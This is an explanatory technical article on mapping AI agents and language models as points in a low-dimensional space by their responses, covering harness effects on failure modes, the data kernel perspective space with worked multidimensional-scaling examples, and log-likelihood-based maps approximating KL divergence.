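# Behavioural maps of AI agents: placing agents in a low-dimensional space by how they respond

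## What it means to place agents on a map

A behavioural map shows AI agents as points in a common space, where agents that respond more similarly to the same inputs lie closer together. An AI agent is a program that takes actions to carry out a task. Today it is usually a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with access to tools such as a web browser or a company's records. People mostly compare agents using leaderboards, which rank them by the share of tasks they complete. A map is meant to show some of the differences in behaviour that this ranking leaves out.

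A ranking by success rate can leave out important differences in how agents fail. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on jobs such as refunding a duplicate charge, where the agent should check certain facts before it changes anything. It ran the model GLM-5.2 in two harnesses, ZCode and Inspect. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, manages its history and runs it step by step. On the 131 tasks that called for exactly one action, the model succeeded 32.1% of the time in ZCode and 31.3% of the time in Inspect, but it failed in different ways. In ZCode it acted before it had the necessary evidence in about 66% of cases and almost never failed to act. In Inspect it acted too early in 29% of cases and took no action in 37%. A shop would want to know whether its refund agent tends to pay out unchecked or to leave the customer waiting,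 and it can't learn this from the success rate.

Agents can also get similar scores by solving different tasks. Lin and colleagues ran another model, Qwen3.8-Flash, on 570 tasks in two harnesses, and it solved 62.1% in Qwen Code and 59.3% in Inspect. It solved 75 tasks only in Qwen Code and 59 only in Inspect, so the outcomes differed on 134 tasks, but a leaderboard would show only the net difference of 16. Some of the disagreement must be luck, since an agent that tries the same task twice may succeed only once. The researchers ran every task three times and counted it as solved if at least two attempts succeeded, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it.

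In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 25 of 50 command-line tasks in each of two harnesses, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, but failed in different ways. Six of the OpenHands-SDK failures were plausible but wrong solutions that the agent accepted as finished, while OpenCode had none of these. Another six OpenHands-SDK runs hit a limit on the number of turns, but this difference is less informative because OpenCode had no such limit. With a different model, MiniMax M2.5, there were eight plausible but wrong solutions in OpenHands-SDK and again none in OpenCode, so Vats and Golev attributed the pattern to the harness.

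### A questionnaire for agents

A behavioural map is easiest to understand with people. Suppose three friends rate, from 1 to 5, how much they enjoy parties and how much they enjoy an evening alone with a book. Ana gives 5 and 1, Ben gives 4 and 1, and Cleo gives 1 and 5. If we plot the party rating on the horizontal axis and the book rating on the vertical axis, each friend becomes a point. Ana and Ben are 1 unit apart, Ben and Cleo are 5 apart, and Ana and Cleo are about 5.7 apart. If we instead add up each person's ratings, as a leaderboard adds up solved tasks, Ana and Cleo both get 6, even though they are the furthest apart on the map.

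A list of numbers such as (5, 1) is a *vector*, and each place in the list is a *dimension*. The *distance* between two vectors here is the ordinary straight-line distance, found by squaring the difference in each dimension, adding the squares and taking the square root. The same rule works for a hundred questions, although nobody can draw a space of a hundred dimensions. Answers to different questions often overlap, since people who like parties, for example, tend to like weddings too. A few dimensions can therefore often capture most of the differences, so mapmakers compress long lists of responses into short ones. This loses some detail, and drawing the result as a flat picture usually loses more.

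The same terms apply to agents. An *agent* is the whole system that responds. It can be a language model together with its harness and its context (the instructions and other text it is given), or a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions that a program has learned through trial and reward, as in game-playing systems. A *probe* is a fixed input that every agent receives, such as a question, a passage of text, a position in a game or a recording of earlier work on a task. The *response* is what the agent returns, which may be an answer, an action or a probability. An agent's *coordinates* are the vector that gives its position, and a *behavioural map* is a set of agents with coordinates in one space, where distance reflects difference in behaviour on the probes.

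Unlike the three friends, an agent can answer the same question in several ways, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks among them at random according to those probabilities. We therefore describe an agent by a *probability distribution*, which gives each possible response a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to one. Comparing two agents means comparing their distributions.

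The most common measure for that is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) describes it in terms of message length. Suppose that at a certain point in a task, one agent searches the files half the time and asks the user the other half, while a second agent searches nine times in ten and otherwise asks. A long record of either agent's choices can be sent in less space by using a code that gives that agent's frequent choices shorter symbols. If the first agent's record is sent in a code designed for the second, the message is longer than necessary by an average of 0.74 bits (yes-or-no symbols) per choice. That excess is the KL divergence. Sending the second agent's record in a code designed for the first adds only 0.53 bits per choice. KL divergence therefore depends on the order in which the agents are compared,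 while the distance between two points on a map is the same in both directions, so any map that aims to reproduce KL divergence has to deal with this mismatch.

### Weights, activations and behaviour

An agent's coordinates can come from its internals as well as its behaviour. Researchers have compared neural networks by their *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and by their *activations*, the intermediate numbers a network computes as it turns an input into an output.

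*Agent Embeddings* (Chang, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2019) mapped agents by their weights. The agents were tiny networks that play Cart-Pole, a simulation in which the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The group trained 74,000 of these networks, each with 212 weights, and then trained another network to compress each agent's weights into 32 numbers and expand them again. Those 32 numbers were the agent's coordinates. Points between a poor agent and a good one often expanded into networks of middling skill, as one would hope of a map. In many other cases, though, the in-between network did far better or far worse than the agents at either end. The method also did not scale to networks with 21,840 weights that recognise handwritten digits. The example networks it learned from were over 95% accurate, but none of the networks it produced reached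 30%.

A more basic drawback of using weights as a guide to behaviour is that two networks can behave identically even when their lists of weights look far apart. Reordering the units inside a network, together with their connections, moves many of the weights to different places in the list without changing what the network does.

Networks with similar activations can also behave differently. Chang and colleagues compared ten good pole-balancers with ten bad ones on 10,000 game situations. The good networks matched each other slightly better than the bad ones did in their middle layer, with an average mismatch of 2.75 against 3.13, but worse in their decisions, at 0.32 against 0.09. This is weak evidence, because each group had only ten networks and some of the spreads exceed the averages. The difference in the middle layer could easily be chance. Still, the result is a reason to be wary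 of assuming that networks that look alike inside will act alike.

Outsiders can map a closed model only by its behaviour, because the company that sells access to it keeps the weights and activations private and returns only text. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024) designed the method in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* for this situation, and it needs only a model's answers. Some other behavioural measures need more. The maps in *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) rely on the probability that a model assigns to a given action, so the group could include only models with public weights. A model whose interface does not return those probabilities cannot be placed on such a map.

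### One model, many agents

One reason to map behaviour even when the weights are public is that a map of weights has only one point per model. GLM-5.2 in ZCode and GLM-5.2 in Inspect would share a point, although one tends to act too soon and the other often fails to act. Fujikawa and colleagues define an agent as a language model paired with a harness, and on their maps the same model in two harnesses has two positions.

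Context can also separate agents with identical weights. Helm and colleagues took one model, a version of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, and treated it as 550 different models by giving each its own sentence about the statistician Ronald Fisher, placed in front of every question. Half the sentences were about his contributions to statistics and half about his involvement in eugenics. The main dimension of the map separated the statistics group from the eugenics group.

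The case for counting a new agent whenever a sentence in the prompt changes is that language models lack the stability that lets us treat a person as the same individual from day to day. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) reports that changes of context unrelated to values or personality still shifted the values that models expressed, and by more than human values shift over years of development. It proposes treating a language model as a "superposition of perspectives" rather than as an individual. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) notes that responses may also vary widely between configurations of the same model.

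It is harder to say how much the harness matters, because the evidence on scores is mixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, examined 20 models that had each been run in at least three harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. For 14 of them, the score varied by 10% or more across harnesses. On a different coding test, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes only 0.3% of the variation in success to the harness, compared with 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. But a harness can change what an agent does even when it has little effect on success. On that same test, the model Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) per solved task in one harness as in another.

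The harness's effect also depends on the model. Lin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better in its own developer's harness than in Inspect, while GLM-5.2 did worse in ZCode. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), the harness that used the fewest tokens varied by model and benchmark. Harnesses do not reliably add or subtract the same amount for every model, so one cannot reliably rate models and harnesses separately and combine the results. This is a good argument for treating the model-harness pair as the unit.

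Some habits come from the model alone or the harness alone. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) gives examples from Kimi K3 in five harnesses. Several of the harnesses started coding tasks in the wrong Python environment, so the agent hit import errors and retried repeatedly. Another kind of waste occurred at nearly the same rate in all five, so it probably came from the model or the tasks.

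If the rule that a new context makes a new agent is applied strictly, every message in a conversation creates a new agent. In practice, the mapmaker chooses what to keep fixed, typically the model, harness, standing instructions and sampling settings, and varies only the probe. This choice is a convention, and a different one would produce a different set of points.

### From psychology to acting agents

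In 1952 the psychologist Warren Torgerson set out a method of multidimensional scaling, which takes a table of differences between pairs of things and finds points whose distances match the table. Psychologists could use it to map how people perceive stimuli, based on their judgements of how different each pair seems. Helm and colleagues cite Torgerson's paper for the same step in their own method, which maps language models instead of stimuli.

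Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains policies by reward, developed its maps differently. A policy is a function that specifies what an agent does in every possible state. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (Li, Rozada and Ribeiro, 2026) turns policies into vectors because functions are awkward to compare or reuse directly. *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2018) derived vectors from behaviour alone, by training a network to turn a recorded episode of play into coordinates. The coordinates from one episode had to help a second network imitate the same agent in another episode, and episodes by the same agent had to land closer together than episodes by different agents.

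Grover and colleagues tried this on 25 simulated wrestling robots, with ten recorded bouts for each pair. They used the coordinates to predict the outcomes of new pairings of robots from the network's training data, with up to 73% accuracy. For robots outside the training data, accuracy reached 60% at best. In a cooperative game, a speaker communicated more effectively when it had the listener's coordinates.

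In a learned space of this kind, the distances between policies are a by-product of what the network learned to do. Li and colleagues point out that training a network to tell policies apart tends to produce a fragmented space, while training it to reproduce them gives a smooth space in which neighbouring policies may not be similar.

Maps of language models mostly avoid this by fixing the formula for distance in advance. *Tracking the perspectives of interacting language models* (Helm, Duderstadt and colleagues, 2024) followed collections of models with an early version of the data kernel perspective space, a map built from answers to shared questions. A 2025 map placed 1,018 language models by the probabilities they assign to shared texts. In 2026 Fujikawa and colleagues extended that approach to agents that act over many steps, and placed 100 models in a common harness on one map. They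 then watched eleven of the models do the same household task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and all eleven succeeded. Four of the five models nearest to Google's Gemma 4 31B on the map took the same short route as Gemma, while three of the five models closest to it in size took a longer route.

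## Coordinates from answers to shared questions

The data kernel perspective space (DKPS) places agents on a map using only their answers to a shared list of questions. Researchers ask each of n agents the same m questions, r times each, and turn the answers into one point per agent. The method varies slightly between papers. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, 2025) sets it out as an algorithm and proves how accurate the resulting positions are.

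### From answers to distances

The method first turns each answer into a text embedding, a vector that a separate neural network computes from the text. Texts with similar meanings usually have vectors that are close together. Acharyya and colleagues used an embedding model that turns an answer of any length into 768 numbers.

An agent may give different answers to the same question, so the method averages the embeddings of r answers. It then stacks the averages for all m questions into a table with one row per question. With 100 questions, each agent's table holds 76,800 numbers.

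To compare two agents, the method takes the straight-line distance between their tables, treating each entry as one dimension. Dividing this distance by the square root of m gives a typical difference per question, which doesn't grow just because there are more questions.

The same steps work for anything whose output an embedding model can process. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* mapped an image generator under instructions to imitate up to 100 artists. *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (Browder, Duh and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 English sentences as the questions and put a set of human translations into Zulu on the same map as 20 sets of machine translations.

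Suppose, for example, that there are two yes/no probes, and we use the frequency of "yes" in place of a text embedding. Agent A always says yes to the first probe and never to the second, so its responses are (1.0, 0.0). Agent B has (0.8, 0.2) and agent C has (0.0, 1.0). A and B differ by 0.2 on each probe. The squared differences add up to 0.08, the square root of that is about 0.283, and dividing by the square root of 2 gives a distance of 0.2. B and C are 0.8 apart, and A and C are 1.0 apart. Since 0.2 and 0.8 add up to 1.0, all three agents fit on a straight line, with B between A and C.

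### From distances to coordinates

With more agents nobody can find the arrangement by eye, so the method uses Torgerson's multidimensional scaling, now known as classical multidimensional scaling. It begins by squaring all the distances and then *double-centring* them. From each squared distance it subtracts the average of that row and the average of that column, adds back the average of the whole table, and multiplies by −½. For A, B and C the result is:

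| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.24 |
| **B** | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| **C** | −0.24 | −0.12 | 0.36 |

Every entry in this table is the product of two numbers from the list 0.4, 0.2, −0.6. For example, the entry for A and C is 0.4 × −0.6. The three numbers in the list are the agents' coordinates on the line, measured from the centre of the group, and they reproduce the distances exactly.

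In general, such a list comes from the table's leading *eigenvector*, which, suitably scaled, gives the numbers whose products come closest to the whole table. Its *eigenvalue* measures how much of the table it accounts for. The second eigenvector, scaled the same way, best fits what remains after subtracting those products, and so on. Each eigenvector gives every agent another coordinate. For A, B and C, the first eigenvalue is 0.56 and the others are zero, so one dimension is enough.

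Now we add agent D, which says yes to everything and so has responses (1.0, 1.0). It is about 0.71 from A, 0.58 from B and 0.71 from C. No point on the line is at those distances from all three, so we need a second dimension to place D. When we redo the calculation with all four agents, the first two eigenvalues are 0.57 and 0.18, and the remaining two are zero.

Rotating, flipping or shifting a DKPS map leaves the distances between agents unchanged, so "left" and "right" have no meaning of their own. Classical scaling puts the direction in which the agents differ most on the first axis, but someone still has to work out what that direction represents.

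Some DKPS papers, including *Consistent estimation*, use another kind of multidimensional scaling. It searches for the points that minimise the *raw stress*, which is the sum, over all pairs, of the squared difference between the distance on the map and the distance in the table. If the map has enough dimensions, both methods reproduce the distances exactly. With fewer dimensions they can produce different maps, and the raw-stress search may have several equally good solutions that aren't just rotations of each other.

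### How many dimensions to keep

In real tables, the eigenvalues rarely drop to zero, because random variation in the answers adds a little to all of them. Analysts often plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and look for a sudden drop, but they don't always agree on where it is. Helm and colleagues instead used an automatic rule from Zhu and Ghodsi's *Automatic dimensionality selection from the scree plot* (2006).

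The rule tries every cut between "large" and "small" values. For each cut, it treats the two groups as samples from two bell curves with different centres and the same width, and calculates how probable the observed values would be. It keeps the cut for which this probability, called the *profile likelihood*, is highest. This is the cut that leaves the least spread within the two groups. Zhu and Ghodsi give the example 10, 9, 3, 2, 1. With a cut after the second value, the squared deviations from the two group averages add up to 2.5. With a cut after the third, they add up to about 29, and the remaining cuts give larger sums, so the rule keeps two dimensions.

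Zhu and Ghodsi call it naive to treat the eigenvalues as independent samples, and they say the rule is somewhat arbitrary, as is looking for a drop in a plot. The rule still gave sensible answers in their tests. On 542 scanned images of the digit 8, where the eigenvalues fell smoothly with no obvious gap, it gave 22 dimensions, while a slower method based on shuffling the data gave 20.

Still, a rule that looks for a big drop can discard a real difference. The four agents above need two dimensions for an exact map, with eigenvalues 0.57, 0.18, 0 and 0. Noise would turn the zeros into very small numbers, and the rule would then group 0.18 with them and keep only one dimension. D then lands between B and C, about 0.35 from B instead of 0.58, and the map does not show that D is the only agent that says yes to everything. An example with four agents proves little about the rule in general, but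 a single unusual agent adds little to the overall spread of a large collection, so a short list of coordinates tends to lose what makes that agent unusual.

According to *Consistent estimation*, a map with many dimensions may also need more data before it stabilises, although one with few dimensions may stabilise quickly at a poor approximation. The paper's experiments use two dimensions throughout so that the maps can be drawn.

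### Adding an agent to a finished map

Recalculating the whole map to include a new agent may move all the existing points. The alternative is to add a point to the finished map, a problem the statistician J. C. Gower studied in 1968. Trosset, Tan and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Sample Embedding with Proximity Data* that the many methods proposed since then follow one of two strategies.

The simpler strategy is *projection*, which keeps the existing map fixed and places the new agent at the nearest point on it. If we had mapped only A, B and C and then projected D onto their line, D would be placed at −0.1, between B at 0.2 and C at −0.6. An agent that answers each probe yes or no at random, with equal probability, actually lies at that point. An agent that answers no to every probe would also be projected there, although it is 1.0 away from D, the same distance as between A and C.

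*Restricted reconstruction* keeps the distances between the old agents but also tries to preserve how far the new agent is from the centre of the group. If X is the table of old coordinates, b the list of centred products between the old agents and the new one, and β the new agent's squared distance from the centre, this strategy looks for the position y that minimises

2‖Xy − b‖² + (‖y‖² − β)².

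Projection minimises only the first term, but the second can make a large difference. In an example from Trosset and colleagues, four objects lie at most 10 units apart, and a fifth is about 20 units from each of them, in a direction that the two-dimensional map leaves out. Projection puts the fifth object in the middle of the four. Restricted reconstruction puts it about 19 units away, which correctly shows that it is unlike the others, although its direction on the map is arbitrary.

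Restricted reconstruction helps much less for D, giving −0.17 instead of −0.10, because moving D further along the line would spoil its distances to A, B and C. D's squared distance from the centre should be 0.26, but at its projected position it is only 0.01. By checking for gaps like this, a mapmaker can tell when a new agent differs from the old ones in a way the map cannot represent, and can then redo the map with another dimension.

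Trosset and colleagues think the right strategy depends on the map's purpose. Projection suits a map whose original agents are meant to define the space. Restricted reconstruction suits cases where new kinds of difference matter, such as watching for agents that behave unlike all earlier ones, and projection is risky in those cases.

### Dividing by the number of questions

The DKPS papers scale the distances differently. The October 2024 paper by Helm and colleagues divides them by m, the number of questions, while the November 2025 paper by Acharyya and colleagues divides them by the square root of m. The choice changes how the distances behave as the number of questions grows.

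Suppose every text embedding has norm at most L. Then two agents' average answer embeddings for one question are at most 2L apart. Over m questions, the square root of the sum of these squared distances is at most 2L√m. Dividing by √m keeps the result at or below 2L for any number of questions, whereas dividing by m gives a bound of 2L/√m, which shrinks towards zero as m grows.

Agents A and C disagree completely on both probes, and dividing by m puts them about 0.71 apart. If we add 198 more probes, the distance falls to 0.07 even though they disagree completely on those too. Dividing by √m gives 1.0 in both cases.

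For a single map with a fixed list of questions, the choice of divisor multiplies every distance by the same number, so each agent's nearest neighbours stay the same. The choice matters for theorems about what happens as m grows without limit. Helm and colleagues assume that the text embeddings are bounded and that each distance approaches some limit. With division by m, that limit is zero for every pair, so the "true" map that the estimates approach has all the agents at a single point.

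*Consistent estimation* has the same problem. It also divides by m, and it notes that real models can produce only finitely many outputs, so their embeddings are bounded. Dividing by √m instead fixes this. The expected squared error in an agent's table is then the variance of its answers, averaged over the questions and divided by r. The paper's central condition is that this quantity goes to zero, so the estimated distances still approach the true ones. The rest of the argument holds as long as the true distances converge.

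The scaling also affects how to read one of the paper's experiments, which compared maps of ten agents, made from one language model with different contexts, against a reference map built from 174 questions with 50 answers each. Adding questions seemed to improve the maps more than adding repeats did. But if the experiment used the formula as printed, a map from 20 questions would be about three times as large as the reference map, and the comparison rotated the maps without resizing them. Part of the apparent benefit of extra questions may therefore come from the map shrinking towards the size of the reference map.

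Later papers use different conventions. Browder and colleagues still divide by m. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, don't divide at all, so their distances grow as they add questions. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, average the squared distances over the questions before taking the root, which is equivalent to dividing by √m. Comparing raw distances between these papers therefore requires checking each formula.

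### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems compare the map drawn in practice with an ideal one. The drawn map uses the average of r answers from each agent to each question. The ideal map uses the exact average, which would take infinitely many repeats to find.

*Consistent estimation* proves that the drawn map approaches the ideal one as r grows. This holds when the agents and questions are fixed, when the number of questions grows, and when the number of agents grows too. If there is a limit on how much an agent's answers vary, m and n can grow at any rate, as long as r also keeps growing. The guarantee is weak because it doesn't specify how large r must be for a given accuracy. When the number of agents grows, it also covers only the distance between a typical pair, so a few agents could still be badly misplaced.

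The 2025 concentration bounds are more demanding because they limit the error for every agent at once. Acharyya and colleagues show that, with high probability, the error is at most a polynomial in n/√(mr). The number of answers per agent (mr) therefore has to grow faster than the square of the number of agents (n). With a fixed list of questions, doubling the number of agents requires more than four times as many repeats of each question (r). An earlier version of the theorem, which Helm, Johnson and Priebe still quote, required r to grow faster than the cube of n.

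Such a bound would let an analyst test whether two agents really differ. If every agent is within a distance κ of its ideal position, two agents that appear more than 2κ apart can't share an ideal position.

The bound depends on strong assumptions. The ideal map must have a fixed number of dimensions however many agents it contains, and even its weakest dimension must stand out clearly from the noise. Acharyya and colleagues prove that the signal grows fast enough if the agents fall into a fixed number of groups whose members have identical average answers, and each group makes up a steady share of the total. They suggest that many fine-tuned copies of a few base models would fit. That seems optimistic, since people fine-tune a model to change its answers.

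The experiments stay within these assumptions. In a simulation with two questions and random vectors in place of answers, the average error fell from 0.235 with 5 agents to 0.149 with 25, while the bound fell from 1.59 to 0.38. A second experiment used Google's small Gemma 2 model, also with two questions, and the agents had only four distinct sets of average answers among them. The error was 0.0133 with 8 agents and 0.0064 with 35, staying below the bound each time.

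The error fell because the number of repeats rose steeply, from about 300 answers per question with 8 agents to more than 17,000 with 35. The researchers drew these answers with replacement from a stored pool of 5,623 for each agent and question, and treated the pool's average as the true value. The test therefore confirms that sampling error shrinks as expected under favourable conditions, but it doesn't show how well the method works on a varied collection of real agents.

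Researchers often collect only one answer per question. Helm and colleagues did so in all their 2024 experiments, although their theorems require r to grow. One answer is enough if the agent always gives the same one. Language models come close to this at *temperature* zero, a setting that makes them always pick the most probable next piece of text. Otherwise, the right balance between asking more questions and repeating each one more depends on how much the answers vary.

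Helm and colleagues prove that a rule for predicting some property of an agent, such as its safety score, does as well on estimated positions as on ideal ones once there are enough questions and repeats. With enough agents as well, the rule can approach the best prediction that the ideal positions allow. Helm and colleagues state that these results don't show how much better one could predict with full knowledge of the agents. Even the ideal positions may leave out what matters, because the questions didn't cover it or because averaging the answers removed it.

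Helm, Ohata and Priebe later closed part of this gap for the task of sorting agents into two classes. Their version compares the whole distribution of answers to each question instead of only the averages. They prove that, with enough questions and enough labelled agents, the best rule that uses the map comes as close as one likes to the best rule that uses the agents' complete behaviour. The proof requires an embedding model that never gives two different answers the same vector. It also requires a map with enough dimensions, which can be far more than two, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the two-dimensional maps that people usually look at.

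### "Was RA Fisher great?"

Helm and colleagues made 550 agents from one LLaMA-2 model by giving it different sentences about Ronald Fisher. They tried to predict how often each agent would say yes to the question "Was RA Fisher great?" The question has no correct answer, and the sentences about statistics and those about eugenics push the model toward opposite answers.

The researchers first measured the ground truth by asking each agent the question until they had 100 valid yes-or-no answers. They then built the map from 100 other questions about Fisher, such as what his best-known statistical theorem is and when he introduced a certain method. ChatGPT wrote these questions, and each agent answered each one once. The researchers embedded the answers by averaging the LLaMA model's own final-layer activations.

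The researchers predicted each agent's rate of saying yes by copying the rate of the nearest other agent on the map. They left out each agent's rate in turn and measured the squared error of the prediction. The agent stayed on the map, so the test didn't involve adding agents later.

Predictions improved a lot with more questions, whatever the number of agents. More agents also helped, but made little difference when there were few questions. This makes sense, because a nearest neighbour is only useful if the map is accurate enough to identify it. The result is also encouraging because the test question was not among the 100 that produced the map, so answers to fairly dry questions about Fisher's career helped predict how the agents would judge him as a person.

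The 2025 bound offers little support for a map like this one. With 550 agents each answering 100 questions once, n/√(mr) is 55, but it should be small. Unless repeated answers barely vary, the theorem can't explain why the predictions worked.

Many of the 550 agents were also near-copies of one another. The researchers wrote 50 sentences about Fisher and made the other 500 by adding the name of a fruit, such as "banana", to the end of each one. Every agent therefore had ten near-copies that differed from it by a single irrelevant word. When a near-copy is on the map, it is likely to be the agent's nearest neighbour and to say yes at almost the same rate.

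Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the copies probably affect the size of the error but don't expect them to change the comparison between different numbers of agents and questions. This is doubtful for the number of agents. If the labelled agents are a random selection from the 550, the chance of including at least one of the target's near-copies is about 17% with 10 agents and 87% with 100. Some of the improvement with more agents probably comes from including these copies. The paper's other experiments, on detecting sensitive training data and predicting toxicity and bias, are harder tests in this respect because they used models with different weights.

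## Coordinates from the probability given to shared texts

Researchers can also map language models without asking them to write anything, by calculating the probability each model gives to every text in a fixed set. Models that give high probability to the same texts lie close together. This method needs no embedding model. It also needs no repeated answers, because a model gives the same text the same probability every time, apart from small numerical differences.

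### From probabilities to coordinates

A language model gives a probability to each successive token in a text, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. This product is tiny for anything longer than a few words, so researchers add up the logarithms instead. The total is the text's *log-likelihood*, a negative number that is closer to zero for more probable texts. A model's *log-likelihood vector* lists its log-likelihoods for all the shared texts. Two models' vectors are comparable even if the models split text into tokens differently, because each entry covers a whole text.

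*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* turns these vectors into coordinates in two centring steps. Suppose models A and B give three texts the following log-likelihoods:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −10 | −30 | −20 | −20 |
| **B** | −14 | −31 | −24 | −23 |

The first step subtracts each model's average, which leaves (10, −10, 0) for A and (9, −8, −1) for B. This removes differences in how well the models predict the texts overall, so the new numbers no longer show that A gave every text a higher probability than B did.

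The second step subtracts each text's average across the models, which is now 9.5, −9 and −0.5. This removes differences in how easy the texts are for models in general. A is then at (0.5, −1, 0.5) and B at (−0.5, 1, −0.5), so A does relatively well on texts 1 and 3, and B on text 2.

The second step moves every model by the same amount, so it doesn't change any distances. The first step reduces the squared distance between A and B from 33 to 6, and the gap between their averages accounts for the whole drop of 27. Removing that gap eliminates any constant error in a model's scores, but it also hides a real difference in how well the two models predict text.

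### Why squared distance approximates KL divergence

The centred coordinates are useful because, for similar models, the squared distance between two models' coordinates is roughly proportional to the KL divergence between the models. Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second models give to a text, and let d = log(p/q). The KL divergence from the first model to the second is the average of d over texts drawn from the first model. With natural logarithms, it is measured in *nats*, each about 1.44 bits.

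By the definition of d, q equals p times e^(−d). The second model's probabilities must add up to one, so, averaging over texts drawn from the first model,

E[e^(−d)] = 1.

When d is small, e^(−d) is close to 1 − d + d²/2. Putting this into the equation gives

E[d] ≈ ½ E[d²].

The left side is the KL divergence. The right side is almost half the variance of d, because the variance is E[d²] − (E[d])² and the last term is negligible when d is small. Therefore

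KL ≈ ½ Var(d).

The coordinates give this variance. Subtracting B's coordinates from A's leaves, for each text, the value of d minus the average of d over all the texts, so the squared distance between A and B divided by the number of texts is the variance of d. Here that is 6/3 = 2, and the estimated KL divergence is 1 nat.

The approximation is close for a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time. For heads, d is log(0.5/0.6), or −0.182, and for tails it is log(0.5/0.4), or 0.223. Over flips of the fair coin, the average of d is 0.0204, which is the true KL divergence, and half the variance of d is 0.0206.

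Now suppose the second coin lands heads 99% of the time. The true KL divergence is 1.61 from the fair coin to the biased one and 0.64 in the other direction, but the estimate is 2.64, larger than either. The error comes mainly from tails, where d is 3.91, so e^(−d) is 0.02 but the approximation 1 − d + d²/2 gives 4.74.

The source of the texts also starts to matter. In practice they come from a collection that neither model wrote, and the proof assumes that both models are close to whatever process produced it. With the 60% coin, calculating the variance from that coin's flips instead of the fair coin's changes the estimate only from 0.0206 to 0.0197. With the 99% coin, it changes the estimate from 2.64 to 0.10.

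Real texts contain hundreds of tokens, so d is rarely small for a whole text, but the approximation can still be accurate. For 100 flips of the fair coin and the 60% coin, the true KL divergence is 2.04 and the estimate is 2.06, because both quantities add up over independent flips. The estimate can be far too high when one model has a steady advantage on one kind of text. If one model predicts every line of legal text slightly better than another, doubling the length of the texts roughly doubles the KL divergence but quadruples what this advantage adds to the variance.

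The 2025 paper tested the approximation only indirectly, because nobody can add up a model's probabilities over all possible texts. For two versions of Llama 2, distances calculated token by token had a correlation of 0.89 across texts with the exact KL divergence of the next-token probabilities. For 287 models that split text into the same tokens, whole-text distances had a correlation of 0.90 with a token-by-token estimate. The second result is weaker evidence because that estimate depends on a similar variance approximation.

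### The map of 1,018 models

The map covers 1,018 models, mostly popular ones with 1 to 13 billion weights. Each model scored the same 10,000 passages of up to 1,024 bytes from the Pile, a large public collection that includes web pages, scientific papers, court opinions and computer code. A model with 7 billion weights took about ten minutes to score them on one graphics processor.

Models from the same family, such as Llama 2, Mistral or Gemma, tend to cluster together. The nearest neighbour of Meta's Llama 3 8B is a re-upload of the same model, at an estimated KL divergence of 0.003 nats per text, and eight of the next nine have Llama 3 in their names. But specialisation can matter more than family. The ten nearest neighbours of CodeGemma 2B, a Google coding model, are all coding models from other developers.

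The centred coordinates have 10,000 dimensions, but 42 dimensions capture 90% of the variation and 82 capture 95%. The published plots are two-dimensional and use t-SNE, which tries to keep close neighbours together but doesn't preserve larger distances, so the gaps between clusters mean little. The plots are also made from the uncentred vectors, so they reflect both how well each model predicts the texts overall and which texts it predicts best.

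A model's coordinates also predict its benchmark scores. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the coordinates to the scores of 996 models on six benchmarks, and tested it on models left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.94 for a test of school mathematics to 0.97 for science questions, and was 0.98 for the average of all six. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. Many of the models are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models, so a model in the test group often had a close relative in the fitting group, much like the near-copies in the experiment with Ronald Fisher. The researchers acknowledge this and advise reading the results conservatively.

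The map can also reveal *data leakage*, which happens when a model has seen the test material in training. The researchers looked for models that gave the Pile passages high probability but did comparatively badly on benchmarks. These were largely the models whose developers listed the Pile as training data. The first centring step removes any part of this advantage that is the same for every passage, but if a model has memorised only some passages, the difference stays in its coordinates.

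Adding a model to this kind of map is easier than adding one to a DKPS map. The new model's coordinates are its scores on the same texts, minus its own average and the existing text averages, and no other model moves. Oyama, Kishino and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood Variance as Text Importance for Resampling Texts to Map Language Models*, reduced the number of texts needed by favouring those on which models' centred scores varied most. About 2,200 of these texts estimated KL divergence as accurately as 5,000 random ones, and a similar number were enough to place 120 new models on a map of 898. However, they were no better than the same number of random texts for predicting benchmark scores.

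### A common scale for differences

Because every model scores the same texts, researchers can compare very different kinds of change on one scale. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) did this with the same 10,000 passages in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They included the Pythia models, whose developers published many *checkpoints* (copies saved during training), and models before and after *quantisation*, which stores the weights with fewer bits to reduce the resources needed to run the model. They divided the estimated divergences by the average text length to express them in bits per byte.

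| Comparison | Median estimated KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.011 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in training | 0.067 |
| Same design trained from different random starts | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantisation | 0.44 |
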